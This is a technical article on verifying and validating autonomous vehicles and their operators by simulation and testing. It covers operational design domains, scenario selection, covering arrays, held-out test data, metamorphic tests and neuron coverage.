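# Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems and Their Human Operators by Simulation and Testing

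## What is tested, and what verification and validation mean

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world for some period without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, uncrewed ships and some weapons, but not chess programs, which don't act in the physical world. Most autonomous systems still have an operator, a person on board or remote who supervises the machine, assists it or takes over from it. Before an authority allows the machine onto a public road or a battlefield, somebody has to show that the machine and its operator together will do the job safely. Engineers divide that work into verification and validation.

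Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users and the public need in real use. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) draws nearly the same distinction in its glossary, which ties verification to a specification requirement and validation to the sponsor's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. For a civilian vehicle, the needs of other people on the road count too. Test and evaluation supplies much of the evidence for both verification and validation. Testers run the system or a part of it, compare what happens with the requirements, and judge what the results mean. The system under test can be one component, a whole machine, or a machine plus its operator. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in a different sense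 when they call the examples they use to tune a model during training "validation data".

An invented example shows how a system can pass verification and fail validation. An automated shuttle carries passengers around a town while one remote operator supervises it from a control room. Its specification requires it to stop for any object in its lane and to call the operator if the object stays there. Engineers put boxes, bicycles and mannequins on a closed road, and the shuttle stops and calls every time, so it passes verification. When the service opens in October, the shuttle also stops for wet leaves and carrier bags. The cars behind it brake hard, and passengers miss their trains. The shuttle calls so often that the operator gives a call about a child lying in the road the same quick glance as the rest. The shuttle still meets every requirement, but it fails validation because it does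 not work for passengers, other drivers or the operator.

A system can also lose its validation without changing. The guidebook gives the example of a ground vehicle designed for American roads with full lane markings. If commanders then need it in Britain, where traffic drives on the other side, the vehicle still meets its specification but is no longer validated for its intended use.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

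Military writers describe what an autonomous system does as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Suppose the shuttle approaches road works. Its cameras and other sensors turn light and echoes into digital data (observe). Software identifies an orange shape as a cone and the figure beside it as a person holding a sign, and adds both to the shuttle's model of its surroundings (orient). Other software chooses an action, such as slowing, stopping or asking for help (decide), and the brakes and steering carry it out (act). By then the scene has changed, partly because of what the shuttle did, and the loop starts again.

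Learned components, meaning software trained on examples rather than programmed with rules, are used mostly in the orient step. In the guidebook's sketch of a ground vehicle, a learned component interprets the camera video, while the route planner may follow complex hand-written rules. A third component combines their outputs to control braking, steering and signalling. Learning has a larger role in other designs, such as NVIDIA's self-steering system PilotNet, in which a single trained network turns camera images into steering commands without an internal map of the terrain. Some autonomous systems have no learned components.

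A human operator in the loop approves or rejects what the machine proposes, while one on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong. When the human is out of the loop, the machine runs without oversight. One vehicle can operate in all three ways in a single trip. The guidebook's vehicle drives itself on clear roads, but when it detects a construction crew, it pulls over and signals a control room. A remote operator steers it through the one-lane stretch and then hands control back. So testers have to check the handovers as well as the driving, including the case where the vehicle signals for help and nobody responds.

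A failure in one step of the loop looks much like a failure in another from outside. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (2019), David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses (a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government), considers a vehicle that crashes into a tree. The vehicle may have failed to detect the tree, or detected something but not recognised it as a tree. It may not have represented trees as impassable. It may have planned a bad path around the tree, or chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse. Each of these needs a different repair, and a test that records only the crash can't show which one occurred.

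Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, make the same point about a fatal accident in which the system under test was a car together with its driver. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night, and the safety driver aboard could not prevent it. It was unclear from early accounts whether the cause was a hardware failure, a software defect or a deliberate design choice.

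### The traditional test sequence

Testing a complicated machine usually starts with analysts writing requirements, ideally specific enough to check. Engineers then test every component alone, which for software means unit testing, one small piece of code at a time. Next, they join the components and run integration tests to find problems where the parts connect. Finally, the customer runs acceptance tests on the finished product and decides whether to take it. The American military version has more stages (early research, the manufacturer's own tests, two rounds of government testing, follow-up after delivery), each informing a formal decision about the programme. The guidebook calls it a "waterfall". In theory, good requirements are all an outside firm needs to build an acceptable system, and all a test organisation needs to write its tests.

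This works well for many machines, including some with a little autonomy. An anti-lock brake decides when to pump, but as Sparrow and colleagues point out, it only compares the reading from one easily understood sensor with a threshold. Testers can step through the whole range of inputs and expect no surprises between tested values. An autonomous system poses new problems of assurance only if it has at least one of the features that Tate (2019) names in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*: too many possible states, responses that jump when inputs barely change, opaque reasoning, behaviour that shifts over time, and behaviour that emerges from interactions between parts.

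Tate also lists where confidence in a system has traditionally come from. Testers tried every case, proved properties mathematically, or used designed experiments, in which they picked a modest number of test points by a statistical plan and inferred what happens in between. Designers added monitors that check the system while it runs, and a trained human was at the controls. The harder kind of autonomy weakens nearly all of these sources of confidence.

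### Why the sequence strains

Autonomous systems work in open environments, where many conditions vary. A tester can vary temperature, cloud, rain, wind, sun angle, visibility, terrain, traffic, pedestrians, animals and, for a weapon, the enemy. The guidebook puts the number of possible combinations in the range of billions to trillions. For example, twenty factors with four settings each give 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, which would take roughly 35,000 years to test at one per second. Designers can reduce the number by stating an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, but a town street at rush hour still allows an enormous number of combinations.

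Most of the trillion cases are surely near-duplicates of others, but testers can't tell beforehand which ones. Testing only a sample is also difficult to justify. Pollsters can rely on a thousand voters because they know the population they are sampling, but Sparrow and colleagues argue that for autonomous systems the relevant distributions are probably unknown, even without an adversary. Designed experiments have a related weakness, because they assume that the response is smooth between test points.

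**Requirements are incomplete.** In the guidebook's example, a team wants a robot arm to grasp a tool without hitting anything else in its workspace. The team first writes that the arm shall not contact objects, but this conflicts with its requirement that the arm shall grasp the tool, which is an object. It then lists the objects the arm shall not contact, which permits contact with anything missing from the list. Alternatively, the team drops the detail as untestable and keeps only a high-level statement, which gives the designer too little guidance.

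Better drafting can't close every gap in the requirements, because the team writing them doesn't know what situations the machine will encounter. Documents for human crews could always leave a lot out because people use common sense. A bus driver doesn't need to be told not to block the exit of a fire station while waiting for a missing passenger, but an autonomous shuttle does. If the requirements omit this, the shuttle can pass verification and still block a fire engine, so gaps in the requirements leave more problems for validation to catch.

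**Learned behaviour has no readable specification.** In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, but a trained network has no such lines. The patterns it uses depend on its training data, and its designers may not know what they are. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vision component that seems to recognise stop signs but triggers a stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red. It would pass every test in which the only red thing was a stop sign. Researchers found a milder case in PilotNet when they analysed which pixels drove its steering. Its steering depended very little on the road surface and relied instead on features that mark where the road isn't. No engineer specified this way of steering, though it may be a perfectly good one.

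Retraining makes this worse because the same data can yield a different model on each training run. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for the later stages of military testing, tells testers to plan for this variation. It focuses on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and generative AI until procedures for them mature.

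**Tasks move from a trained human to the machine.** A driving test doesn't check whether the candidate knows that trees are solid. Human training and common sense prevent many failures that nobody has written down, and testers have to cover these explicitly once a machine takes over the task. The guidebook describes this as a shift of responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Human operators also fail, and the guidebook acknowledges that accidents with crewed military systems kill several people every year. But people tend to fail in different ways at different times, whereas machines with the same design and training are likely to fail identically, possibly all at once, as Sparrow and colleagues warn.

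Keeping a person in the system doesn't restore the old situation. In missile defence there may be too little time for human judgement, and operators may trust the machine blindly or not at all. Tate asserts that real-time teamwork between human and machine needs a more sophisticated case for safety than full autonomy would. The briefing labels this an assertion and gives no measurements to support it. It seems plausible for testing, because the tester has to vary the person as well as the machine. It doesn't follow that the team is less safe, since full autonomy removes the person as a fallback.

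There is less agreement on what should replace the waterfall than on what is wrong with it. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) examines a scheme more like a driving licence, in which an authority permits use within limits identified by testing, and evidence accumulates throughout development and use. The guidebook likewise calls for continuous testing from early research until long after delivery. The licensure scheme also depends on instruments inside the machine, on the theory that a system that acts correctly for the right reasons will keep doing so in untested situations. Applying this theory requires engineers to determine a trained network's reasons for acting, which Sparrow and colleagues still listed as an open problem in 2018.

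### Developmental and operational testing

Testers use a few settings. In simulation, software replaces the surroundings and often the machine, so a crash does no physical damage. On a test track or range, testers put the real machine through staged situations in a place closed to the public. In live operation, the machine does its actual job among people who have no part in the test, usually with someone ready to intervene at first.

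Tests in any of these settings can be developmental or operational, depending on their purpose. Engineers use developmental testing to look for faults and measure technical progress while they are still building the system. Under Pentagon policy, it should begin while the requirements are still in draft, so that testers can object to any that can't be tested. Operational testing checks whether the system does its job in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. For weapons, the formal criteria are effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality.

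The 2024 manual adds questions about whether users can predict and interpret what the machine does, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react. It also calls for testers to keep a separate set of test data that developers never see. Developmental testing corresponds loosely to verification, and operational testing to validation. For the shuttle, trials on a closed road with the manufacturer's engineer at the console would be developmental, while trials with an ordinary control-room employee at the console, six hours into a shift in leaf season, would be operational.

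In the US military, an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the second kind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 in May 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and staffing had recovered only to 45 by that September. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as finished tests and cancelled projects. Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The GAO identified this as a risk but did not report any faulty weapon that had gone undetected.

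The Pentagon is moving part of its evaluation of autonomous systems into actual use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that under Project Agincourt, an autumn 2026 initiative to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems the military buys in quantity. Combat is the most realistic test environment achievable, but faults that earlier tests missed can harm troops and bystanders there. The October letter setting out the plan gave no date for operational testing to begin.

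## Describing operating conditions and choosing test cases

Someone has to choose the conditions for a test before running it. For the town shuttle, this means describing where and when it will drive, turning that description into situations a tester can stage, and choosing a few from the very large number of possible situations.

### Writing down the operating conditions

The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) gives makers of self-driving road vehicles a common format for describing the operational design domain (ODD). It arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy, from broad classes down to single attributes. Scenery covers fixed surroundings such as zones, lanes, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity, while dynamic elements include other traffic. The shuttle's ODD might allow streets with a speed limit of 40 km/h or less, by day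 or night, in rain or snow, as long as visibility is at least 50 metres.

Both people and software must be able to read the ODD, because the vehicle must detect when it is leaving its permitted conditions. A programmer can't implement "no thick fog", but can implement a minimum visibility of 50 metres if the shuttle can measure visibility or receive a reading from a weather station. The ISO standard has a separate clause on monitoring attributes.

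The standard also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions at the place where somebody wants to use the vehicle. If the shuttle's ODD excludes thick fog and the town has it on twenty mornings a year, the two don't match, and testing inside the ODD won't reveal the problem. The town can cancel the service on those mornings or buy a different shuttle. ISO wrote the standard mainly for levels 3 and 4 of the industry's scale of driving automation, where vehicles drive themselves only under stated conditions. A level 5 vehicle would drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

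### From conditions to scenarios

A scenario adds actors, and what they do over time, to the conditions listed in an ODD. PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation that ended in 2019, described scenarios at three levels of detail, and many engineers now use its terms. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a child steps out from behind a parked van as the shuttle approaches". A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, so the shuttle travels at 10 to 40 km/h and the child appears 5 to 30 metres ahead, moving at 1 to 4 metres a second. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, such as 30 km/h, 12 metres and 2 metres a second. ISO 34502, a companion standard from 2022, covers the wider process of scenario-based safety evaluation.

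Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains an unlimited number of them. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one way to choose. An algorithm first picks combinations of intervals, such as a shuttle at 10 to 20 km/h with a fast-moving child. It then draws exact values at random within those intervals, often weighted by how common they are on real roads. Finally, it groups the draws into clusters to find typical hazardous cases and keeps the centre of each cluster as a test. The resulting list is short, but it tends to leave out extreme cases because each cluster's centre is an average.

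### Where scenarios come from

Experts can write scenarios before a vehicle exists, often by working backwards from what could go wrong. For example, *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) derives its list of malfunctions from STPA, a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe control actions, such as braking too late or unnecessarily. However, experts only write down what they think of, and the shuttle's experts thought of boxes and bicycles but not wet leaves.

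Crash records describe real events, so their realism is not in question. But nearly all recorded crashes involve human drivers, so the records include many cases of drunk and drowsy driving and very few of errors by automated vehicles, such as braking hard for a plastic bag. They also leave out most near misses.

Driving logs record large amounts of ordinary traffic, including near misses, and show how often events happen, but they cover rare events poorly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes this point about road layouts, noting that a tester who picks routes at random is unlikely to cover roundabouts well, even after many routes. The remedy is to sort the junctions on a map by shape and choose routes that visit each kind. The behaviour of other road users is harder to sort, and no such map of it exists.

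Software can also generate scenarios from a model of the ODD, by combining road layouts, weather and actors in combinations that no log contains. Many generators concentrate on dangerous scenarios, called critical scenarios, and some use search algorithms to look for failures directly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* adds the condition that the vehicle must be capable of handling the scenario. A shuttle at 30 km/h covers two metres in a quarter of a second, so if a child steps out two metres ahead, no brakes can prevent a collision, and testers learn nothing about the software from the failure.

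### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose the shuttle's testers settle on ten factors and give each one four levels.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Road layout | straight, crossroads, roundabout, bus stop |
| Lane markings | clear, worn, missing, temporary |
| Road surface | dry, wet, leaves, ice |
| Light | daylight, low sun, street lighting, dark |
| Weather | clear, rain, light fog, snow |
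| Data link to control room | good, slow, intermittent, lost |
| Other traffic | none, light, heavy, queue |
| Object in lane | none, carrier bag, cyclist, child |
| Shuttle speed | 10, 20, 30, 40 km/h |
| Calls waiting for the operator | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The last factor describes the operator, who is included because they are part of the system under test. Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. That is too many for a crew to test on a closed road, though a simulator might run them all.

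The crew can instead aim to include every pair of levels from different factors at least once, such as ice with darkness or a child with a lost data link. There are 45 ways to choose two factors out of ten, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, which makes 720 pairs. There are 120 ways to choose three factors, and each choice has 64 combinations of levels, which makes 7,680 triples.

These numbers shrink quickly because every run tests many pairs at once. In a smaller case, three factors have two levels each: dry or rain, day or night, empty road or busy road. Testing all combinations would take eight runs, but four are enough to cover every pair: dry-day-empty, dry-night-busy, rain-day-busy and rain-night-empty. These runs include rain with night and rain with a busy road, but not rain, night and a busy road together.

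Mathematicians call such a list a covering array. Its strength is the number of factors in each combination it covers, so an array that covers all pairs has strength two. With ten factors, a single run contains 45 pairs, so covering all 720 takes at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 runs. Sixteen runs are enough for up to five four-level factors, but Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, showed by exhaustive computer search that seven factors need 21. Ten factors need at least as many, because deleting three columns from a ten-factor array leaves a seven-factor one. The best known array for ten factors has 24 runs, so the minimum is somewhere from 21 to 24.

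Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2019), in *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays*, found a 24-run array by simulated annealing, a randomised search that accepts fewer bad changes as it goes on. Their array has room for twelve factors, so the shuttle's testers could add two more without adding runs. If they picked levels at random instead, 24 runs would miss about 150 of the 720 pairs on average, and they would need just over 100 runs to bring the expected number of missed pairs below one.

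Covering larger combinations takes many more tests. The next table gives the figures for ten factors with four levels each. The bounds for pairs come from Kokkala and colleagues, and the rest come from Colbourn and colleagues. Later searches may have shortened some of the longer arrays.

| Combinations covered | How many there are | Runs needed, at least | Smallest array listed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
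| Pairs | 720 | 21 | 24 |
| Triples | 7,680 | 76 | 112 |
| Fours | 53,760 | 304 | 508 |
| Fives | 258,048 | 1,216 | 2,044 |
| Sixes | 860,160 | 4,864 | 11,197 |

According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, such test sets grow in proportion to vᵗ log n, for n factors with v levels each and combinations of size t. Extra factors therefore add few tests, and NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors. Extra levels add many more tests, and each step from pairs to triples to fours multiplies the number of tests for the shuttle by roughly four or more.

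Looking up the best array has become harder. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, reports that the standard reference tables went offline in 2025 after the mathematician who maintained them retired, though copies survive. The tables also cover only cases in which every combination can occur. Some of the shuttle's combinations can't, such as a speed of 40 km/h in a queue, so the testers have to exclude them without losing the valid pairs in the same run.

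### How many factors a failure needs

Each run contains 120 triples, so a 24-run array contains at most 2,880 of the 7,680. A team that runs only these tests assumes that few of the shuttle's failures need three conditions at once. NIST researchers have collected most of the evidence on whether that assumption holds.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. For each failure, they counted how many conditions had to be present at the same time to trigger it. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. None of the failures they reviewed required more than six conditions.

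Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, tests of all pairs of conditions would have caught 97 per cent of the flaws, and no flaw needed more than four conditions to trigger it. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures. The most relevant case for autonomy is the Remote Agent, software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Pairwise tests caught more than 80 per cent of the flaws in two classes in its planner, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Across studies, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) put the share of flaws that pairwise tests catch at 50 to 97 per cent.

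NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the "interaction rule" and concludes that tests of all four-way to six-way combinations are effectively exhaustive, "within reason". For the shuttle, that would take 508 to 11,197 runs, which is practical in a simulator. But Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the data "certainly not conclusive". The data came from six studies, one of which used errors that researchers had planted.

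There are good reasons to doubt that the rule applies to a shuttle. A driving system is real-time software, and according to the 2004 paper, the approach may not work as well for such software, where failures can depend on the order of events. The studies also counted program inputs and settings, which often have a few distinct values, whereas a camera image has millions of pixels, and "rain" is a person's label for how rain changes them. The sample may also make the rule look more reliable than it is, because another 233 medical device recalls lacked the detail needed to count conditions, and failures that need many conditions are the hardest to reproduce and describe.

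NIST nevertheless recommends measuring coverage of input combinations for autonomous vehicles. Testers of ordinary software check which lines of code their tests have run, but this doesn't work for many learned components, so NIST suggests that input coverage may be the only way to judge whether testing is adequate. This argument depends on a lack of alternatives, but some researchers measure activity inside the neural network instead. Kuhn (2024) makes a more modest use of input coverage that looks sound, measuring which combinations existing training and test data contain and treating the missing ones as places to look for problems.

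### Designed experiments and boundary tests

A covering array works well for finding faults, where each run passes or fails, but poorly for measuring how much each condition matters. To estimate the separate effects of ten four-level factors on stopping distance, an analyst needs 31 numbers (one average, plus three differences for each factor), and 24 runs are too few to estimate them all.

A designed experiment can separate the effect of one factor, such as ice, from that of another, such as darkness. One common type uses an orthogonal array, in which every pair of levels from two factors occurs equally often, not just at least once. Grömping describes a standard construction for four-level factors that has 64 runs and room for 21 factors, with each pair occurring four times. This design needs 40 more runs than the covering array, and the analysis assumes that the effects roughly add up.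 If darkness matters only when there is also a cyclist in the lane, a simple analysis will spread that effect over both factors and understate the danger.

Boundary testing tests the edges of ranges, where programmers often make mistakes. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* combines it with covering arrays. Each continuous factor gets at least one test at the lower and upper edges of its intervals, where feasible, and at any point in between where the demands on safety change abruptly. A covering array then includes combinations of values for pairs or triples of the influential factors. For the shuttle, boundary tests would include visibility of 51, 50 and 49 metres, to check that it keeps driving inside its ODD and stops outside it.

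Suppose the shuttle's software also switches to a different braking rule at 25 km/h, and the switch has a fault. The array's runs at 20 and 30 km/h would miss the fault, but a boundary test would catch it if the testers knew about the switch.

The same scheme uses known orderings of difficulty, such as that lower friction is at least as demanding as higher friction. This reduces the number of test runs, because a pass on ice can count as a pass on a wet road. The ordering holds for the physics of braking, but it may not hold once the software's behavior is included. A shuttle that detects ice and slows to a crawl could pass on ice, yet fail to detect leaves on the road and slide into a cyclist.

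### What a coverage figure leaves out

Teams often reduce all this to a percentage. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging test sets in driving simulation, shows how such a score works. For each category d, the tester divides the number of levels that the tests include by the number available, which gives Cov_d. The same calculation for pairs gives Cov_pair. The total is

Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair

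where the weights w_d add up to one and α, between zero and one, sets the balance between single levels and pairs.

Four runs can give the shuttle a perfect score on single levels if the first run sets every factor to its first level, the second sets every factor to its second level, and so on. These runs contain only 180 of the 720 pairs, or 25 per cent. With α at one half, the total score is 62.5 per cent, which looks respectable even though no run puts a cyclist on an icy road or in the dark. The list of missing pairs is much more useful than the score because it shows these gaps.

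Pair coverage, even at 100 per cent, doesn't measure how often each pair occurs in service. If every level appears equally often in the 24 runs, six take place on ice, a far larger share than the shuttle would meet in most towns. One failed run therefore doesn't mean a failure rate of one in 24 in service. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much the mix of cases can change a result, using an image classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent with the proportions reversed. With Germany's actual ratio of about three dogs to four cats, it is 90.7 per cent.

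Wiesbrock, of ITPower Solutions in Berlin, proposes adding probabilities to the description of the ODD. The modeller specifies how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another. For example, snow is more likely in January than in July. Algorithms then calculate the probability of every combination, and testers draw cases in those proportions. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains.

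The proposal solves the problem in the cats and dogs example, but only if someone knows the real frequencies. It also makes rare dangers harder to find. If a child is in the lane on one trip in 100,000, a representative sample of 1,000 trips will almost certainly include no such trip. Testers therefore need covering arrays to look for faults, and representative samples, or results reweighted to match real frequencies, to estimate rates.

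A covered pair may also have had very little testing. In a 24-run array, many pairs occur only once, with the other eight factors at whatever levels the array assigned. Sometimes one factor's level prevents the others from having any effect. If the shuttle parks itself whenever it loses its data link, a run with a lost link never tests how the shuttle handles the cyclist further on, although the pair counts as covered. Grömping mentions a similar problem in ordinary software, where a "help" option makes a program ignore every other option in the same command.

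Finally, coverage figures measure only the listed factors. The shuttle's ten factors don't include reflections from shop windows, mud on a camera or a pedestrian in a Halloween costume, so testers can reach 100 per cent coverage without testing any of these. Preparing for unforeseen conditions is a separate problem.

### How companies choose scenarios

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries about how they test self-driving systems for *In the Driver's Seat*. Six of the companies have more than 10,000 employees. The researchers found seven of the practitioners through their own contacts and did not inspect the tests the practitioners described. This sample can show what some companies do, but not how common those practices are.

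The practitioners take scenarios from standards and regulations, expert knowledge and real-world data, and also generate synthetic ones. They choose scenarios to suit the function under test, using different ones for automated parking than for motorway driving. Several replay or modify recorded drives. A tester at a Chinese manufacturer said the team adds road data and generated scenarios to a collection sorted by environmental and driving conditions. An engineering manager in Belgium complained that AI-generated critical scenarios can be unlike anything in actual driving.

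None of the nine practitioners described an established method for deciding when their scenarios cover enough. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that combinatorial testing and similar methods in the research literature also lack a systematic way to determine how much coverage is meaningful. Two of the practitioners use performance and coverage measures to decide whether to test more, and one of them also relies on engineering experience when those measures are inconclusive. One company releases its system in phases, with a mileage target for each. Two others said that time and resources also limit how much they test.

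## Testing machine-learning components

In most of these scenarios, the outcome depends on learned components. The shuttle can't brake for a child unless the network that interprets its camera images detects the child. Engineers can test this network alone, before the vehicle exists, because the test needs only images and the correct answers.

### Held-out data and average scores

Developers usually train a network on one part of their labelled examples and hold back another part to test it. The score on the held-out part estimates how well the network will do on new examples from the same source. According to *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), developers often split a dataset at random. With driving video, a random split makes the score too high, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and the test part contains many near-copies of training frames. Holding back whole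 drives or whole towns gives a fairer test. The score also becomes less reliable if developers keep retraining and choosing whichever version scores best on the test set, which is a good reason for the Pentagon's rule that some test data must be kept from developers.

High accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data may not carry over to data from other sources. One entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is a compact network that researchers in Romania trained on German traffic signs. It recognised 96 per cent of held-out German signs, but only 88 per cent of Belgian ones and 82 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed sign types with no German counterpart.

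An average can also hide failures within a single source. Suppose the shuttle's team holds back 10,000 images of pedestrians for testing, 9,500 in daylight and 500 in the dark. The network detects 98 per cent of the pedestrians in daylight and 60 per cent of those in the dark, or 96.1 per cent overall. After retraining, it detects 99 per cent in daylight and 50 per cent in the dark. The average rises to 96.6 per cent, although the network now misses half the pedestrians in the dark. Matching the test set to real traffic might not fix this, because pedestrians in the dark may be that rare.

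Testers tag each image with its conditions and calculate a score for each condition. They also count misses and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure combines the two. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian, for example, makes the network miss fewer pedestrians, but the vehicle also stops more often for harmless objects such as wet leaves.

Each condition then needs enough images of its own. If a network detects a share p of n independent examples, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

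± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the 500 dark images, this gives 60 per cent plus or minus 4 points. If only 20 of them also show rain, the margin for dark and rain together is about 21 points, too wide to be much use. Measuring a detection rate of 95 per cent to within one point takes about 1,825 images. The shuttle's ten factors produce 720 pairs of conditions, and each image contains 45 of them, so if every pair were equally common, 16 × 1,825 = 29,200 images would provide 1,825 of each. But some pairs are rare on real roads. If one image in a thousand shows an icy road in the dark, the team needs about 1.8 million images to collect 1,825 of them, unless it deliberately photographs icy roads at night.

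The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, so thirty frames of one cyclist count as roughly one example. If a team splits its results into 100 conditions, about five of the margins of error will not include the true rate, just by chance. One bad score is therefore a reason to collect more images of that condition before redesigning anything.

### Altered inputs and metamorphic tests

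Testers can also add artificial rain, blur or sensor noise to existing images in increasing amounts and record how the detection rate falls. The original labels still apply because the pedestrians stay in the same places. Suppose the shuttle's network detects 97 per cent of pedestrians in clean images, 95 per cent with a little blur and 58 per cent with slightly more. The team can then measure how much the real camera's images blur when the shuttle drives over cobbles, and check whether that is enough to cause the sharp drop in detection.

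Software can simulate rain by drawing streaks over images of a dry street, but these images lack umbrellas, drops on the lens and reflections on wet asphalt. If a network fails on them, testers can check whether it also fails on a real wet road. A pass is fairly weak evidence that the network copes with real rain.

For some outputs there is no single correct answer to use as a label. Several steering angles will take a vehicle safely around a bend. A metamorphic test avoids this problem by comparing the network's outputs for two related inputs. If f(x) is the steering angle for image x, and T is a change that shouldn't matter, such as slightly dimmer light, the test requires

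|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. Pei and colleagues found a striking violation in a network based on NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steering system. It steered left for one image of a road, which was correct, and right, towards a guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same image.

Other metamorphic tests check whether the output changes in a known direction. For example, adding a pedestrian to the road ahead should never increase the planned speed. Testers have to choose these rules carefully. Thick fog doesn't change the correct steering angle but should change the speed, so a test that requires a constant speed in fog would fail a system that behaves correctly. A useless network that steers straight ahead for every image would also pass the darkness test, so metamorphic tests can't replace labelled data.

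DeepXplore, a test generator built by Pei and colleagues, avoids the need for labels in another way. It gives the same image to three networks trained for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. It found thousands of errors across 15 networks, including three steering networks that had scored above 99.9 per cent on held-out images (one minus the mean squared error in steering angle). However, this method can't detect a mistake that all three networks share.

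### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues also wanted to know how much of a network their tests had exercised. Counting the lines of code that had run was no help, because for most of the networks in the study a single random input ran all of them while activating less than 10 per cent of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

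NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Here T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is a threshold the tester picks. (The formula in the paper has "for all x", which doesn't fit the paper's description.) In the paper's illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5 per cent. If a picture of a face then activated two of the other three, coverage would rise to 87.5 per cent.

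DeepXplore uses this measure to guide its search. It starts with an image on which all the networks agree and changes the pixels in small steps. Each step is meant to change one network's prediction while the other predictions stay the same, and to push an inactive neuron above the threshold.

The analogy with code coverage has a weak point. Tests can't expose a bug in a line of code without running that line, but the link between activating a neuron and exposing a fault is less clear, because a neuron has a continuous range of outputs, the activation threshold is arbitrary, and a fault may depend on a combination of neurons that the tests have activated only separately. It was therefore unclear whether higher coverage meant finding more faults, and later experiments have mostly been discouraging.

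*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two are only weakly related. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many subsets of test images with the number of faults each subset revealed. One newer measure, which scores how unusual a network's activations are compared with those in training, correlated positively with faults in only three of 30 configurations. The paper concludes that coverage metrics are "not a good indicator of fault detection".

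*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeats an earlier comparison of two ways to generate tests. It confirms that tests designed to raise neuron coverage are less effective than tests that follow the network's gradient towards a wrong answer. But retraining against the gradient-based tests didn't repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found. Coverage-driven tests may still be worth running as a second search, because they find some different defects.

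The most recent critique, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), partly defends coverage. It argues that coverage differs from fault-finding, since a test set made only of hard cases can reveal many faults while covering little of the network's normal operation. This seems right, but it also means that a high coverage score is no evidence that few faults remain.

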